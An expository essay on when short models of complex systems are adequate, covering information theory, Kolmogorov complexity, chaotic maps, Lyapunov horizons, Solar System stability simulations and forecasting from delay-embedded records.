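# When a short model of a complex system is adequate: predictability, compressibility and emergent behaviour

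## What makes a short model adequate

A model is a description from which someone can work out how a system behaves. Some systems have very short models. For example, one equation gives the position of a frictionless pendulum at any later moment from its angle and speed at a single moment. For other systems, nobody has found a description much shorter than the record of what they did. Whether a short model is adequate often depends on what it is used to predict. A table of average temperatures is enough to predict that July in Berlin will be warmer than January, but no forecaster can say whether a particular day next July will be warmer than the day before it.

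Most of the hard cases are complex systems, a term without a standard definition. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (Xu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) places them between a mechanical clock, whose parts interact simply, and a roll of dice. Complex systems have many interacting parts, and the behaviour of the whole goes far beyond the sum of what the parts do. A short model of such a system describes its behaviour in far fewer bits than a record of that behaviour takes. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

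### State, law and chance

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew all the forces of nature and the positions of all bodies at one instant. If it could also do the calculation, he wrote, nothing would be uncertain for it. The physicist Mach pointed out in an 1882 address, *The Economical Nature of Physical Inquiry*, that Laplace had left out the velocities. Prediction requires them because a pendulum at the bottom of its swing may be moving left or right, and its angle alone does not determine which.

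The state of a system is the set of variables whose present values contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future. For the pendulum, these are the angle and the speed. The law is the rule for getting from the present state to a later one, and the initial condition is the state at the start. Chibbaro and Vulpiani (2017), in *Compressibility, Laws of Nature, Initial Conditions and Complexity*, report that the physicist Eugene Wigner considered separating laws from initial conditions to be Newton's most important contribution to science, above the law of gravitation. They add that outside mechanics, choosing the variables is usually the hard part of building a theory, and that there is no general method for doing it.

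A system is deterministic if its law allows exactly one future for each state, and stochastic if the law fixes only the probabilities of what comes next. Whether it is predictable also depends on the forecaster's instruments and computers. Three bodies that attract one another by gravity obey a deterministic law, but their motion is usually chaotic, which means that small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error doubles every year, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ten years. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time is stochastic, and someone who knows only the bias can predict the next toss correctly at most 90% of the time, but the number of heads in 1,000 tosses will fall within 20 of 900 about 97 times in 100.

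The intelligence Laplace imagined needed four things to predict the future: the state of the world, the laws that govern it, the absence of chance, and the power to finish the calculation. A forecast can fail if any of these is missing.

The usual problem with a turbulent fluid is that its state is not known exactly. Chibbaro and Vulpiani roughly estimate that the number of variables grows as the 9/4 power of the Reynolds number, which indicates how much the nonlinear terms matter in the equations of the flow. In strong turbulence the Reynolds number is typically between a million and a billion, which gives about 10^13 to 10^20 variables to measure.

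In ecology and much of biology, the governing law is unknown. A forecaster can instead search the record for a past moment that resembles the present and predict that the same outcome will follow. But Chibbaro and Vulpiani estimate that fair accuracy in a deterministic system with six effective dimensions requires about 10^12 observations, and each further dimension multiplies that number by a hundred.

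In standard quantum mechanics, the decay of a radioactive atom is truly random. We can use the half-life to predict accurately what fraction of a large sample will decay in an hour, but the theory gives no way to predict when a particular atom will decay.

The last source, infeasible computation, is the easiest to overlook, since the forecaster may already have all the information needed. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short secret number, the seed, into a long string of bits. Given enough of the output and unlimited time, someone could find the seed by trying every possible one, but no real computer could try every 256-bit seed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) requires that no test running in a reasonable (polynomial) time can tell the output from true coin tosses by more than a negligible margin. Cryptographers conjecture that such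 generators exist, but no one has proved it. Some processes are hard to predict even for a person who has the exact state and the exact law, because no method finds the outcome with substantially less work than running them. This property is called computational irreducibility.

In practice the four sources mix, but they are worth separating because they have different remedies. For example, better instruments help with the fluid but not the atom.

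### How short a description can be

Suppose someone wants to send a record of 1,000 tosses of the 90% coin, exactly 900 of which were heads. Writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails takes 1,000 bits. A better code gives short codewords to likely stretches of the record and long ones to unlikely stretches. In Claude Shannon's information theory, the best such code uses log₂(1/p) bits for an outcome of probability p, which is 0.152 bits for a head and 3.32 for a tail. Fractions of a bit are possible because the code works on long blocks. The 900 heads then take 137 bits and the 100 tails take 332, for a total of 469 bits.

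The average per toss, 0.469 bits, is the entropy of the coin:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), with p = 0.9.

Entropy is a lower bound on the average length of any code for the outcomes. The entropy rate of a process is the average number of bits of unpredictable information per step. For independent coin tosses, it equals the entropy of a single toss. It is lower when each step depends on earlier ones, because the earlier steps help predict the next. A sequence that strictly alternates between heads and tails has an entropy rate of zero, even though half its outcomes are heads, as expected from a fair coin.

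The friend cannot decode the 469 bits without knowing the bias, so the sender has to include that too. The message is then a two-part code, a model followed by the data encoded using that model. Boullé, Clérot and Hue (2016) work out the lengths in *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)*. The number of heads in n tosses can take n + 1 values, so stating it takes log₂(n + 1) bits, about 10 here, and the message comes to 479 bits. A coarser list of possible biases shortens the first part to roughly ½ log₂ n bits, about 5 here, plus a small constant. The sender could also state the number of heads and then give the record's position in a list of all sequences with exactly 900 heads, which takes 10 bits plus 464. The record therefore shrinks to a little under half its raw length, and nearly all of the remaining bits describe chance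 outcomes.

The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, uses this count to choose between models. It selects the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D|H), where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits and L(D|H) is the length of the data when encoded using that hypothesis. For the coin, the hypothesis of a fair toss takes no bits to state and leaves 1,000 bits of data. A hypothesis that contains the whole record leaves no data to send but is itself 1,000 bits long. A hypothesis in which the bias depends on the previous toss needs a second number, which adds about five bits. If the tosses are independent, that number shortens the data by less than one bit on average, so the rule would normally exclude it.

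The number of adjustable parameters is only a rough guide to the length of a model. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* describes an experiment with two formulas from psychophysics, Fechner's and Stevens', that relate the intensity of a light to how bright it looks. Each has two parameters. The experimenters generated many samples of four points from Fechner's formula and fitted both formulas to each sample. Stevens' formula fitted better in 67% of the trials. It can fit more patterns than Fechner's, and refined versions of the minimum description length principle count that flexibility as part of a model's length.

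What counts as noise also depends on the model. One of Grünwald's examples is a 10,000-bit sequence that repeats 0001. A model that treats the bits as tosses of a coin that gives 25% ones needs about 8,100 bits to encode the sequence, but a one-line loop prints it exactly. On this view, noise is whatever remains to encode once someone has chosen a model, and nobody can rule out that a different model would make noisy data very compressible.

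If the model can be any computer program, the length of the best description is the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string and then stops. The first million binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but their complexity is small because a short program computes them. Strings with such short programs are rare. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) explain in *Algorithmic Information Theory* that there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself.

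Kolmogorov complexity has two well-known defects as a measure. It depends on the programming language, though only up to a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with the addition of a fixed-length compiler. The constant hardly matters for long strings but can dominate the result for short ones. The more serious defect is that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, meaning that no program can return the complexity of every string. A compressor such as gzip gives only an upper limit, so a file that gzip cannot shrink may still be the output of a short program.

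Entropy and Kolmogorov complexity nearly agree for long records from simple random sources. For example, the complexity of n tosses of a biased coin grows as n times H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of one toss. The two measures can differ greatly when the source is complicated. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the extreme case of a source that always emits the same string. Its entropy is zero because the outcome is certain, but if the string has no short program, its complexity is at least its length. Entropy does not count the bits needed to describe the probabilities. A low entropy rate therefore does not guarantee a short model, because the rule that makes each step predictable may be long.

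Neither measure accounts for running time. The output of a pseudorandom generator has a very short description, the program and its seed, but that description is useless to a forecaster who cannot find the seed.

### Leaving detail out

A model can also be short because it describes less. Coarse-graining replaces a detailed state with a smaller set of variables, such as averages over blocks. The full state of a glass of water lists the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer uses a few fields, such as velocity and temperature, that vary from place to place. Similarly, the number of heads is a coarse-graining of the full record of coin tosses, and the coin's bias predicts the number well but not the full record.

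The equations of fluid flow show that a model can be adequate without predicting a system's detailed behaviour for long. Chibbaro and Vulpiani point out that no simulation of strong turbulence can follow a single experiment for long, so physicists cannot confirm the equations by comparing the two point by point. They trust the equations anyway because these agree with experiment on velocities over short times and, over long times, on spatial averages, statistical regularities and large coherent structures.

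Good coarse variables are not always apparent from the small-scale rules. In a 1972 essay, "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that being able to reduce everything to simple laws does not mean being able to start from those laws and reconstruct the world. Weak emergence is one way to make this precise. Large-scale behaviour is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules but can be derived only by simulating them. Xu and colleagues use a stronger definition, under which no analysis of the individual components can yield emergent properties. Under weak emergence, the derivation is possible but difficult because of the computation it requires.

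### Adequacy

A short model is adequate if it predicts a stated quantity, within a stated tolerance, over a stated time, with the resources the user has. A single number, the coin's 0.9 probability of heads, is an adequate model for someone who wants to predict the number of heads in the next 1,000 tosses to within 20 and can accept being wrong about 3 times in 100. It is useless to someone who wants the exact sequence of the same tosses, because even the most likely sequence, all heads, has a probability of about 10^−46.

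The prediction horizon is the time after which a forecast's error exceeds the user's tolerance, so a user who accepts larger errors has a longer horizon. Xu and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which farmers need forecasts that are right 80% of the time, and the horizon at that accuracy is ten days. Monthly forecasts would then be useless to the farmers, though they might still be useful to someone who needs less accuracy. The review also defines predictability as the highest accuracy any method could reach. Knowing this limit helps to tell whether a poor forecast is due to the model or to the system itself. If at most 90% of a coin's tosses can be predicted, a model that calls 80% correctly can be improved, but one that calls 90% correctly cannot.

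An adequate model need not be true. The spam filters that Grünwald mentions make a "naive Bayes" assumption that the words of a message occur independently of one another once its type (spam or not) is fixed. This is plainly false, but the filters work well enough. A critic of the preference for simplicity asked what good simple models of a complex world could be. Grünwald answers that the preference is a strategy, not a claim about the world. With few data, a simple model usually predicts better than a complex one, no matter how complicated the source of the data is. As the data accumulate, the same strategy may select a longer model.

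### Laws as compressed data

Mach said in the 1882 address that natural laws are nothing more than "concise, abridged description". Galileo's law of falling bodies, together with the acceleration of gravity, replaces a whole table of falls, because anyone can rebuild the table from it. Mach added that a law always contains less than the fact, since it reproduces only the aspect that matters to us. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964) gave the idea of concise description a mathematical form, assigning a higher prior probability to sequences that shorter programs can print. Chibbaro and Vulpiani quote Solomonoff's view that each law of science can become a method for compactly coding the data that gave rise to it.

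Counting bits is a way to test this claim on one system at a time. A table of 1,000 measurements of light passing from air into water, each a pair of angles at 10 bits per angle, takes up 20,000 bits. The law of refraction gives the second angle from the first, so it removes up to half of the table, less the bits needed to record the measurement errors. It does not shorten the first column, whose 10,000 bits have a short description if the experimenter raised the angle in equal steps, but not if the experimenter chose the angles at random. Chibbaro and Vulpiani, who use the same example, accept the saving from the law as genuine compression and call the state of the first column a frozen accident.

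In *Algorithmic randomness in empirical data*, the philosopher James McAllister rejects the claim altogether. He holds that empirical data sets are incompressible, and that laws pick out patterns which the data exhibit with a certain amount of noise. His description of laws is good, but it does not imply that the data are incompressible. The record of the coin is a pattern with a great deal of noise, and it can still be compressed to half its length.

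Chibbaro and Vulpiani raise a harder objection, which is that reproducing a record exactly requires the initial condition as well as the law, and almost every real number between 0 and 1 has a binary expansion with no description shorter than itself. In a stable system, a few digits of the starting state are enough to determine the motion to a few digits for a long time. In a chaotic system, each further stretch of the record requires more digits of the starting state, so the whole description grows with the record even if the law fits on one line. Hosni and Vulpiani (2020), in *Random thoughts about Complexity, Data and Models*, conclude that knowing the rules that govern a phenomenon is not enough to predict its outcomes.

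## The doubling map: a one-line law with incompressible output

The doubling map is one of the simplest systems in which a perfectly known law fails to give long-range forecasts. Its state is a single number x between 0 and 1. At each step the rule doubles the number and drops the integer part:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) mod 1.

Starting from 0.7, doubling gives 1.4, and dropping the whole-number part leaves 0.4. The next values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, after which the sequence returns to 0.4 and repeats those four values forever. Most starting points never settle into a cycle like this. Chibbaro and Vulpiani use the map as a stand-in for three bodies moving under gravity, which share many of its features but are much harder to analyse.

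### Shifting digits

In binary, the places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and so on. Doubling a number moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the integer part deletes the digit that has crossed the point:

x(0) = 0.1101001110…
x(1) = 0.101001110…
x(2) = 0.01001110…

The first binary digit of x shows which half of the interval x is in, 0 for the left and 1 for the right. An observer who records the half at each step therefore copies out the digits of the starting point. The rule creates no new digits, so a computer that stores the starting point to 53 binary places runs out after 53 steps and prints zero from then on.

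A pendulum behaves very differently. For small swings its angle at time t is

θ(t) = θ(0) cos ωt + (v(0)/ω) sin ωt,

where v(0) is the starting angular speed and ω depends only on gravity and the pendulum's length. The cosine is never larger than 1, so an error of 0.001 radians in the starting angle never causes an error of more than 0.001 radians later. Wide swings have no such simple formula, but a computer can still find the angle to any accuracy the user wants. Wider swings also take slightly longer, so a small error in the start does grow, but only in proportion to time. To forecast a wide-swinging pendulum ten times as far ahead, someone needs about one more decimal digit of the starting state. For the doubling map, the same person would need roughly ten times as many digits.

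### The prediction horizon

Two starting points that differ by a small amount δ(0) differ by 2δ(0) after one step and by 2^t δ(0) after t steps, as long as the gap stays small compared with the whole interval. Since 2^t equals e^(t ln 2), the error follows

δ(t) = δ(0) e^(λt), with λ = ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

The constant λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which two nearly equal states move apart. In a map with one variable, each step multiplies a tiny gap by the slope of the map at the current point, so the exponent is the average of the logarithm of the slope over all steps. The doubling map has a slope of 2 everywhere, so its exponent is ln 2.

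The forecast fails when the error reaches the user's tolerance Δ. Setting δ(T) equal to Δ and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ(0)).

With a starting error of 10^−6 and a tolerance of 0.1, the ratio of tolerance to error is 100,000 and the horizon T is 16.6 steps, so the error exceeds the tolerance at the 17th step. A measurement a thousand times more precise raises T to 26.6, a gain of only ten steps, and doubling the tolerance adds one step.

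Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani (2003), in *Complexity Characterizazion of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability*, consider this formula too naive for most real systems. The exponent is an average over infinitely long times and infinitely small errors, but real forecasts have finite errors and cover finite times, during which errors may grow faster or slower than average. In one of their examples, the exponent is nearly irrelevant. A pair of variables turns by a fixed angle at every step and also receives a weak push from a separate chaotic variable whose exponent is ln 2, so the whole system has that exponent too. The rotation leaves errors the same size. If the strength of the push is one millionth, the pushes add at most 1.4 millionths to the error per step, so a forecast of the pair stays accurate to within 0.1 for at least 70,000 steps. The formula gives 17 steps, which is correct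 only for the chaotic variable, so the horizon depends on which quantity the user wants to predict.

### Why almost every starting point is incompressible

The rule that fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits also applies to starting points. The numbers that begin with a given string of n binary digits fill one small stretch of the interval, and these stretches are all the same length. The starting points whose first n digits can be shortened by more than ten bits therefore occupy less than a thousandth of the interval.

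In 1966 the Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf extended this to infinite sequences. He called a sequence random if, roughly, it passes every test for randomness that a computer program could carry out. He proved that almost all infinite binary sequences are random in this sense, meaning that fair coin tosses produce an exception with probability zero. The exceptions include the binary digits of every fraction, which eventually repeat, and those of π − 3, which a short program can print. Starting points with such digits lie arbitrarily close to every point, but the probability of picking one at random is zero.

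In *Algorithmic Chaos and the Incompressibility Method*, Vitányi uses incompressibility to prove that, for almost every starting point, no program can do better in the long run than a coin toss at predicting which half of the interval the map will visit next. Suppose a program guessed each digit from the earlier ones and was right 60% of the time over a million digits. The list of its hits and misses would compress to about 971,000 bits, because hits would be more common than misses. Anyone with the program and the list could recover the digits by running the program and reversing each guess marked as a miss. Describing the digits this way would save about 29,000 bits, minus the length of the program, but almost no starting point has digits that can be compressed this much.

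Vitányi accepts that nobody can measure infinitely many digits, and notes that no physical law or constant is known to hold to more than about ten decimals. He therefore proves a version for starting points with finitely many digits. For nearly all of them, the success rate of any fixed program stays close to one half, within a margin that shrinks as the number of digits grows. His proof also covers the logistic map, y(t+1) = 4y(t)(1 − y(t)), which biologists use as a simple model of population growth. If y = sin²(πx), each step of the doubling map in x is a step of the logistic map in y.

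Vitányi distinguishes unpredictability from instability, though the two often occur together. A coin that lands at random on its first toss and repeats that result forever is unstable at first but predictable after one toss. A fixed random sequence is unpredictable, but no small disturbance changes it.

### One bit per step

The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy connects the growth of errors, the information in a record and the length of the record's shortest description. Suppose the possible states are divided into a finite number of cells. Recording which cell the system occupies at each step produces a sequence with a certain entropy rate. The Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the least upper bound of these rates over all ways of choosing the cells.

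Dividing the doubling map's interval into halves gives a rate of one bit per step, because every sequence of halves is equally likely when the starting point is random. Smaller cells do not raise the rate. With 1,024 equal cells, each entry in the record gives ten binary digits of x, but the previous entry already contained nine of them.

Cecconi and colleagues explain the link to the Lyapunov exponent λ by imagining a sender who helps a friend follow a chaotic system to within a tolerance Δ. The sender gives the friend the rule and the starting state with a smaller error δ(0). The friend runs the rule until the error reaches Δ, and the sender then transmits a correction that reduces it to δ(0). Each correction takes log₂(Δ/δ(0)) bits and lasts (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ(0)) steps on average. The sender therefore transmits an average of λ/ln 2 bits per step, whatever the values of Δ and δ(0). For the doubling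 map, this rate is one bit per step.

A system with several variables may stretch errors in more than one direction, and the sender must then correct the error in each. Yakov Pesin proved in the 1970s that, for a broad class of smooth systems, the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. Brudno and White proved that, for almost every starting point, the Kolmogorov complexity of the trajectory per step equals the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy in bits. So no better code could make a long message much shorter.

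### What remains predictable

For almost every starting point, the share of steps that x spends in any interval approaches the length of that interval, because doubling preserves an even spread. For example, x is between 0.3 and 0.4 about a tenth of the time. The numbers that land there come from two intervals, 0.15 to 0.2 and 0.65 to 0.7, whose lengths add up to 0.1.

The histogram of a long run is therefore flat, and a forecaster can predict it without measuring the starting point. Over 1,000 steps from a random start, the number of visits to the left half behaves like the number of heads in 1,000 fair coin tosses, falling between 469 and 531 about 95 times in 100. The flat histogram also gives the right odds for a single distant step. An initial error of one millionth spreads over the whole interval in about 20 steps, so at step 30 each tenth of the interval has a one-in-ten chance of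 containing x. The prediction of a flat histogram fails only for exceptional starts such as 0.7, from which x never lands between 0.45 and 0.55.

Other chaotic systems have uneven histograms. The logistic map spends about 20% of its time in the lowest tenth of its range and 6% in the middle tenth. Both figures follow from the formula y = sin²(πx) and the even spread of x.

### Whether laws compress data

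In 1990 the physicist Paul Davies wrote that chaotic systems "are not algorithmically compressible" (quoted by Hosni and Vulpiani). Chibbaro and Vulpiani reply that the law itself is compressible, and that the output is incompressible because of the starting point.

They compare two messages to a friend on Mars. A few calculation rules can replace a table of logarithms, however long, but lottery results must be sent in full. Sending a trajectory of the doubling map requires both a short rule and a growing list of digits.

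How much the rule shortens the table depends on how precisely the friend wants to know the positions. Suppose the friend wants 1,000 successive values of x, each to ten binary digits. The full table takes 10,000 bits. But each value shares nine digits with the next, so the rule and the first 1,009 digits of the starting point reproduce the whole table. This cuts its length by almost nine-tenths, and for all but one starting point in a thousand, no method can remove more than ten further bits. If the friend wants to know only whether each value lies in the left or right half, the table is 1,000 bits long and the rule doesn't shorten it.

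Davies is therefore right about the coarse record but not the fine one. Chibbaro and Vulpiani correctly identify the source of the remaining bits, but "incompressible" is also too strong for the output in their account. It is accurate to say only that the output's shortest description keeps growing by one bit per step.

In the table of light rays that obey Snell's law, the law of refraction, a column of randomly chosen incoming angles is incompressible, even though nothing in the experiment is chaotic. The experimenter adds new information with each choice of angle, whereas in the doubling map all the information was in the starting point.

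Chibbaro and Vulpiani partly agree with McAllister that a law captures only a regularity in noisy data, but add that distinguishing the regularity from the noise requires the right resolution and a separation between large and small scales. McAllister's description fits the second column of the refraction table well, with Snell's law as the regularity and the measurement errors as the noise. It fits the doubling map badly, because an exact record of the map contains no measurement errors or outside disturbances, yet the sender still has to transmit one bit per step. Those bits specify the state, and a forecaster who discarded them as noise could not predict even the next few steps.

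McAllister also argues from the history of science. One of his examples, discussed in Wheeler (2019), *Compressibility and the Algorithmic Theory of Laws*, is Johann Balmer's 1884 formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Balmer's data agreed with it to within one part in 40,000. McAllister considers this impressive but denies that it is compression, since the formula does not reproduce the data exactly. However, the formula supplies roughly the first 14 bits of each wavelength, so a sender would need to transmit only the small differences. With enough wavelengths, this easily saves more bits than it takes to state the formula.

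Twardy, Gardner and Dowe made a similar reply in 2005, citing many published uses of codes made up of a fitted curve and the deviations from it. McAllister answered that such a code contains one deviation for every data point, so the message for an infinite data set is still infinite. Wheeler responds that nobody has shown that the universe contains infinite data. A simpler response is to count bits per data point. A code that halves this number is useful however long the record is, and the complexity in Brudno's theorem is also a rate of this kind.

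Wheeler defends the view that the laws of nature are the algorithms in the shortest description of all the data in the universe. He argues that chaos is compatible with this view because data that look irregular locally may come from a simple rule and a simple initial state. This holds for the doubling map started from π − 3 but fails for almost every other starting point, so his argument depends on the assumption that the universe began in a simple state.

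His account of the laws that scientists actually use is more convincing. He compares them to lossy compression, which makes image files smaller by discarding some detail. The usual formula for a pendulum's period, 2π√(l/g), ignores friction and the width of the swing. For a pendulum that swings 20 degrees to each side, the true period is about 0.8% longer than the formula gives. Adding a correction makes the formula more accurate but longer.

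### The planets

Davies used the planets as an example of compressible data in 1995, because Newton's laws give their positions at all times from their positions and velocities at one time. This works very well over human history. It even works for slow changes in the orbits over a million years, which the pre-computer methods of Lagrange and Le Verrier estimate well, according to *Is the Solar System Stable?* (2012). Over much longer times, the inner planets are chaotic. Jacques Laskar reported in 1989 that their Lyapunov time (1/λ, the time in which a small error grows by a factor of e, or about 2.7) is about 5 million years.

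The horizon formula for the doubling map also applies to the Solar System. An error of one millimetre has to grow by a factor of 1.5 × 10^14 to match the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The natural logarithm of that factor is 32.6, and multiplying by 5 million years gives 163 million years, the figure in *Dynamic stability of the Solar System* (2015). Starting from an error of one metre would shorten the horizon by only 35 million years. *Is the Solar System Stable?* puts the practical limit at about 100 million years. A single path calculated beyond that limit is only one of many possible futures. The atmosphere reaches its horizon within weeks.

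Laskar used this sensitivity to search for unstable orbits. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) describes simulations of the planets backwards in time, which is possible because the laws of motion work the same way in both directions. In each stage of 500 million years, he moved the Earth by 150 metres in four directions to create slightly different pasts, then continued from the point at which Mercury's orbit was most elongated. A shift of 150 metres after 500 million years corresponds to a change of about 10^−42 metres at the start, far less than the width of an atomic nucleus. After 18 rounds, covering 6 billion years, Mercury's eccentricity had risen above 0.5. (Eccentricity is 0 for a circular orbit and approaches 1 as the ellipse gets longer.) In another experiment, with shifts of 15 metres, Mercury became unstable after 3.5 billion years. These searches showed that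 Mercury's orbit could become unstable, but not how likely that was, because Laskar chose the most extreme path at every stage.

To estimate the probability, Laskar and Gastineau simulated 2,501 slightly different versions of the Solar System over 5 billion years in 2009, using the full equations of motion with corrections for general relativity. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) reports that Mercury's eccentricity exceeded 0.9 in about 1% of these simulations. An orbit that elongated can end in a collision with Venus or the Sun. If the runs are treated as independent samples, about 25 unstable cases give a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. This includes only sampling error, not errors in the model or the numerical method.

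The inner planets thus have a 99% chance of staying on stable orbits for a thousand Lyapunov times. In systems of this kind, errors grow quickly in the angles that describe where the orbits point and much more slowly in the quantities that determine their shapes and tilts, but this does not explain why the chance of instability is as low as 1%. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, calculated all the Lyapunov exponents of a simplified model and found timescales of up to about 500 million years. The longest are associated with combinations of the orbital variables that the motion almost conserves, and the evidence suggests that these combinations limit the chaos.

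The simplified model averages over each planet's motion around its orbit and fixes the paths of the outer planets in advance. It simulates 5 billion years in a couple of hours, while a full simulation takes about a month. A still shorter version, keeping only terms up to the fourth degree in the eccentricities and tilts, takes a few minutes. That version was good enough for calculating the Lyapunov exponents, but it makes instability within 5 billion years orders of magnitude too rare. *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022) confirmed with ensembles of 1,000 to 100,000 runs that terms astronomers usually consider unimportant strongly affect the probability of instability.

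Even the longer averaged model gives a lower risk than the full simulations. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) puts the chance of instability at about 0.5% over the next 5 billion years, half the figure from the 2009 ensemble. The chance rises to 20% by 20 billion years and 50% by 40 billion.

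## A measured record: chaos, chance or pseudorandom numbers

Someone forecasting the doubling map knows the rule but not every digit of the starting point. Often a forecaster does not know the rule either and has only a series of measurements, such as the hourly height of the sea in a harbour or the brightness of a laser. The forecaster may not even know which variables make up the state.

### Rebuilding the state from one variable

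Someone who records only a pendulum's angle can work out its speed from two readings taken a short time apart. The two angles therefore contain the same information as the pendulum's state, which consists of its angle and speed.

Delay-coordinate reconstruction extends this idea to systems whose variables are unknown. Given a record u(1), u(2), and so on, the forecaster chooses a delay τ and a number m, and forms a vector for each time t:

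(u(t), u(t − τ), …, u(t − (m − 1)τ)).

Each vector is a point in m dimensions, and the points trace a path as t increases. *Detecting strange attractors in turbulence* (Takens, 1981) proved that if m is large enough, each point on the path corresponds to exactly one state of the hidden system. Equal vectors are then followed by the same values, so a fixed rule leads from each vector to the next, and the forecaster can try to learn it. The theorem applies to deterministic systems with finitely many variables, measured without noise. It also excludes special cases, such as a measured quantity that one part of the system never affects.

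The required m depends on the dimension D of the attractor, the set of states the system eventually settles into. A loop, for example, has a D of 1. In a plane, it may cross itself like a figure eight, and a small distortion only moves the crossing. In three dimensions, almost any small distortion separates the two strands. In general, a reconstruction has no crossings if m, its number of coordinates, is greater than 2D.

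Crossings have little effect on forecasts if the system is almost never at one. In 1998 Schroer, Sauer, Ott and Yorke conjectured that more than D delays, about half the usual number, are enough to predict the future from almost every point. *On the regularity of time-delayed embeddings with self-intersections* (2025) reports a proof of the conjecture for one standard definition of dimension.

Popovich (2026), in *Contraction versus Recurrence*, uses the meteorologist Edward Lorenz's equations for convection as an example. They have three variables and an attractor of dimension 2.05. Five readings of a single variable are enough to replace the full state, including the two variables nobody measured, because five is more than twice 2.05. One of Popovich's vectors of readings is (7.66, 4.07, 6.26, 12.20, 8.76).

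### Forecasting from similar past states

The simplest way to use such vectors is the method of analogues, which Lorenz described in 1969. The forecaster finds the past state most similar to the present one and assumes that what followed it will happen again. According to *The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012), weather forecasters did this from memory until the First World War. The distance ε between the past state and the present one acts as an initial error. In a chaotic system this error grows at the rate given by the Lyapunov exponent, so the usual horizon formula applies.

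The harder problem is finding a close match at all. By a result called Kac's lemma, the average time between visits to a region is one divided by the share of time that the system spends there. The doubling map spends 2% of its time within 0.01 of a typical value, so it returns there every 50 steps on average. On an attractor of dimension D, the share is roughly (ε/L)^D, where L is the range over which the variables move. The record must therefore contain about

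M = (L/ε)^D = A^D

states, where A is the ratio of the range to the acceptable distance. Matching to within 1% of the range means A = 100, which gives Chibbaro and Vulpiani's figure of 10^12 states for D = 6. At one reading per second, collecting them would take about 32,000 years. With D = 7 it would take over three million. The meteorologist Huug van den Dool estimated in 1994 that finding a match for the weather over a whole hemisphere, to the accuracy of the observations, would take a record of about 10^30 years.

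The formula gives how fast the required record grows, but its actual length also depends on a constant that differs between systems. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a ring of coupled variables, a simplified model of the weather around a circle of latitude. With 21 variables, the attractor had a dimension of about 3.1, and a record of 100 states was long enough to find a match within 1% of the attractor's size, although the formula without the constant gives over a million. With 20 variables, the dimension was 6.6, and ten million states were not enough. Both versions were chaotic, but the one with fewer variables was much harder to forecast from its past.

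Systems without chaos have the same problem. Six undamped oscillators with unrelated frequencies move regularly, and errors do not grow, but the time needed for all six to return close to their present positions still has the form A^6. The wait is long because the method of waiting for a near return assumes almost nothing about the law. A forecaster who guessed that the record was a sum of six regular oscillations could avoid the wait by fitting their frequencies and amplitudes.

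Tidal forecasting succeeded partly because it assumed that water levels were a sum of regular oscillations with known frequencies. Lord Kelvin and George Darwin added 10 or 20 of these oscillations, taking their frequencies from astronomy and fitting their sizes to past records from each harbour. Cecconi and colleagues report that analyses of tide records give a dimension between 3 and 4 at the scales that matter to ships. The sea's full dimension must be very large, because it also contains small-scale turbulence.

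They demonstrate the same effect in a model with five large, slow variables, each coupled to ten small, fast ones. The dimension is about 10 when the forecaster looks for very close matches and about 3 for looser matches. A loose match gives little information about the fast variables, but it can be good enough to forecast the slow ones, whose errors also grow more slowly.

Popovich argues that an observer, such as a Kalman filter, avoids the long wait by running a fitted model alongside the system and correcting it with each new reading. In his Lorenz example, the filter's correction rule settles to within one part in a million after 107 steps, while finding an equally close past state would take an estimated 2 × 10^12 steps. However, he acknowledges that the first tolerance measures the accuracy of the correction rule, while the second measures the distance between states. The 107 steps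 also exclude the data needed to fit the model, so the comparison greatly overstates how much the filter shortens the wait. Even with a better estimate of the present state, chaos still limits forecasts.

### Entropy at a given resolution

In principle, a forecaster can find out whether a record comes from a chaotic rule or from chance by measuring how much new information each reading provides as the readings become finer. Suppose the forecaster divides the range of the variable into cells of width ε and writes down the cell that contains each reading. The entropy rate of this sequence is the ε-entropy, h(ε).

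For the doubling map, h(ε) stays at one bit per step as the cells shrink. For independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is log₂(1/ε), which is one bit at a width of 1/2 and ten bits at 1/1,024. An observer who sees only halves cannot distinguish the two sources but could do so easily with finer readings. As the cells shrink, h(ε) levels off at the Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy in a deterministic system, whereas it grows without limit in a random process with continuous values. *Role of chaos for the validity of statistical mechanics laws* (2008) uses this difference to define chaos as having a finite Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy and noise as having an infinite one.

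No real record reaches this limit, because with very small cells almost every sequence occurs at most once, so its frequency can't be estimated. In *Chaos or Noise* (2000), Cencini, Falcioni and colleagues bound the range of scales over which determinism can be visible. For N readings from a system with D dimensions, vectors of length m and an entropy of h bits per reading, the largest of these scales is at most (N/2^(mh))^(1/D) times the smallest. With a million readings, six dimensions, vectors of length seven and one bit per reading, this bound is about 4.5.

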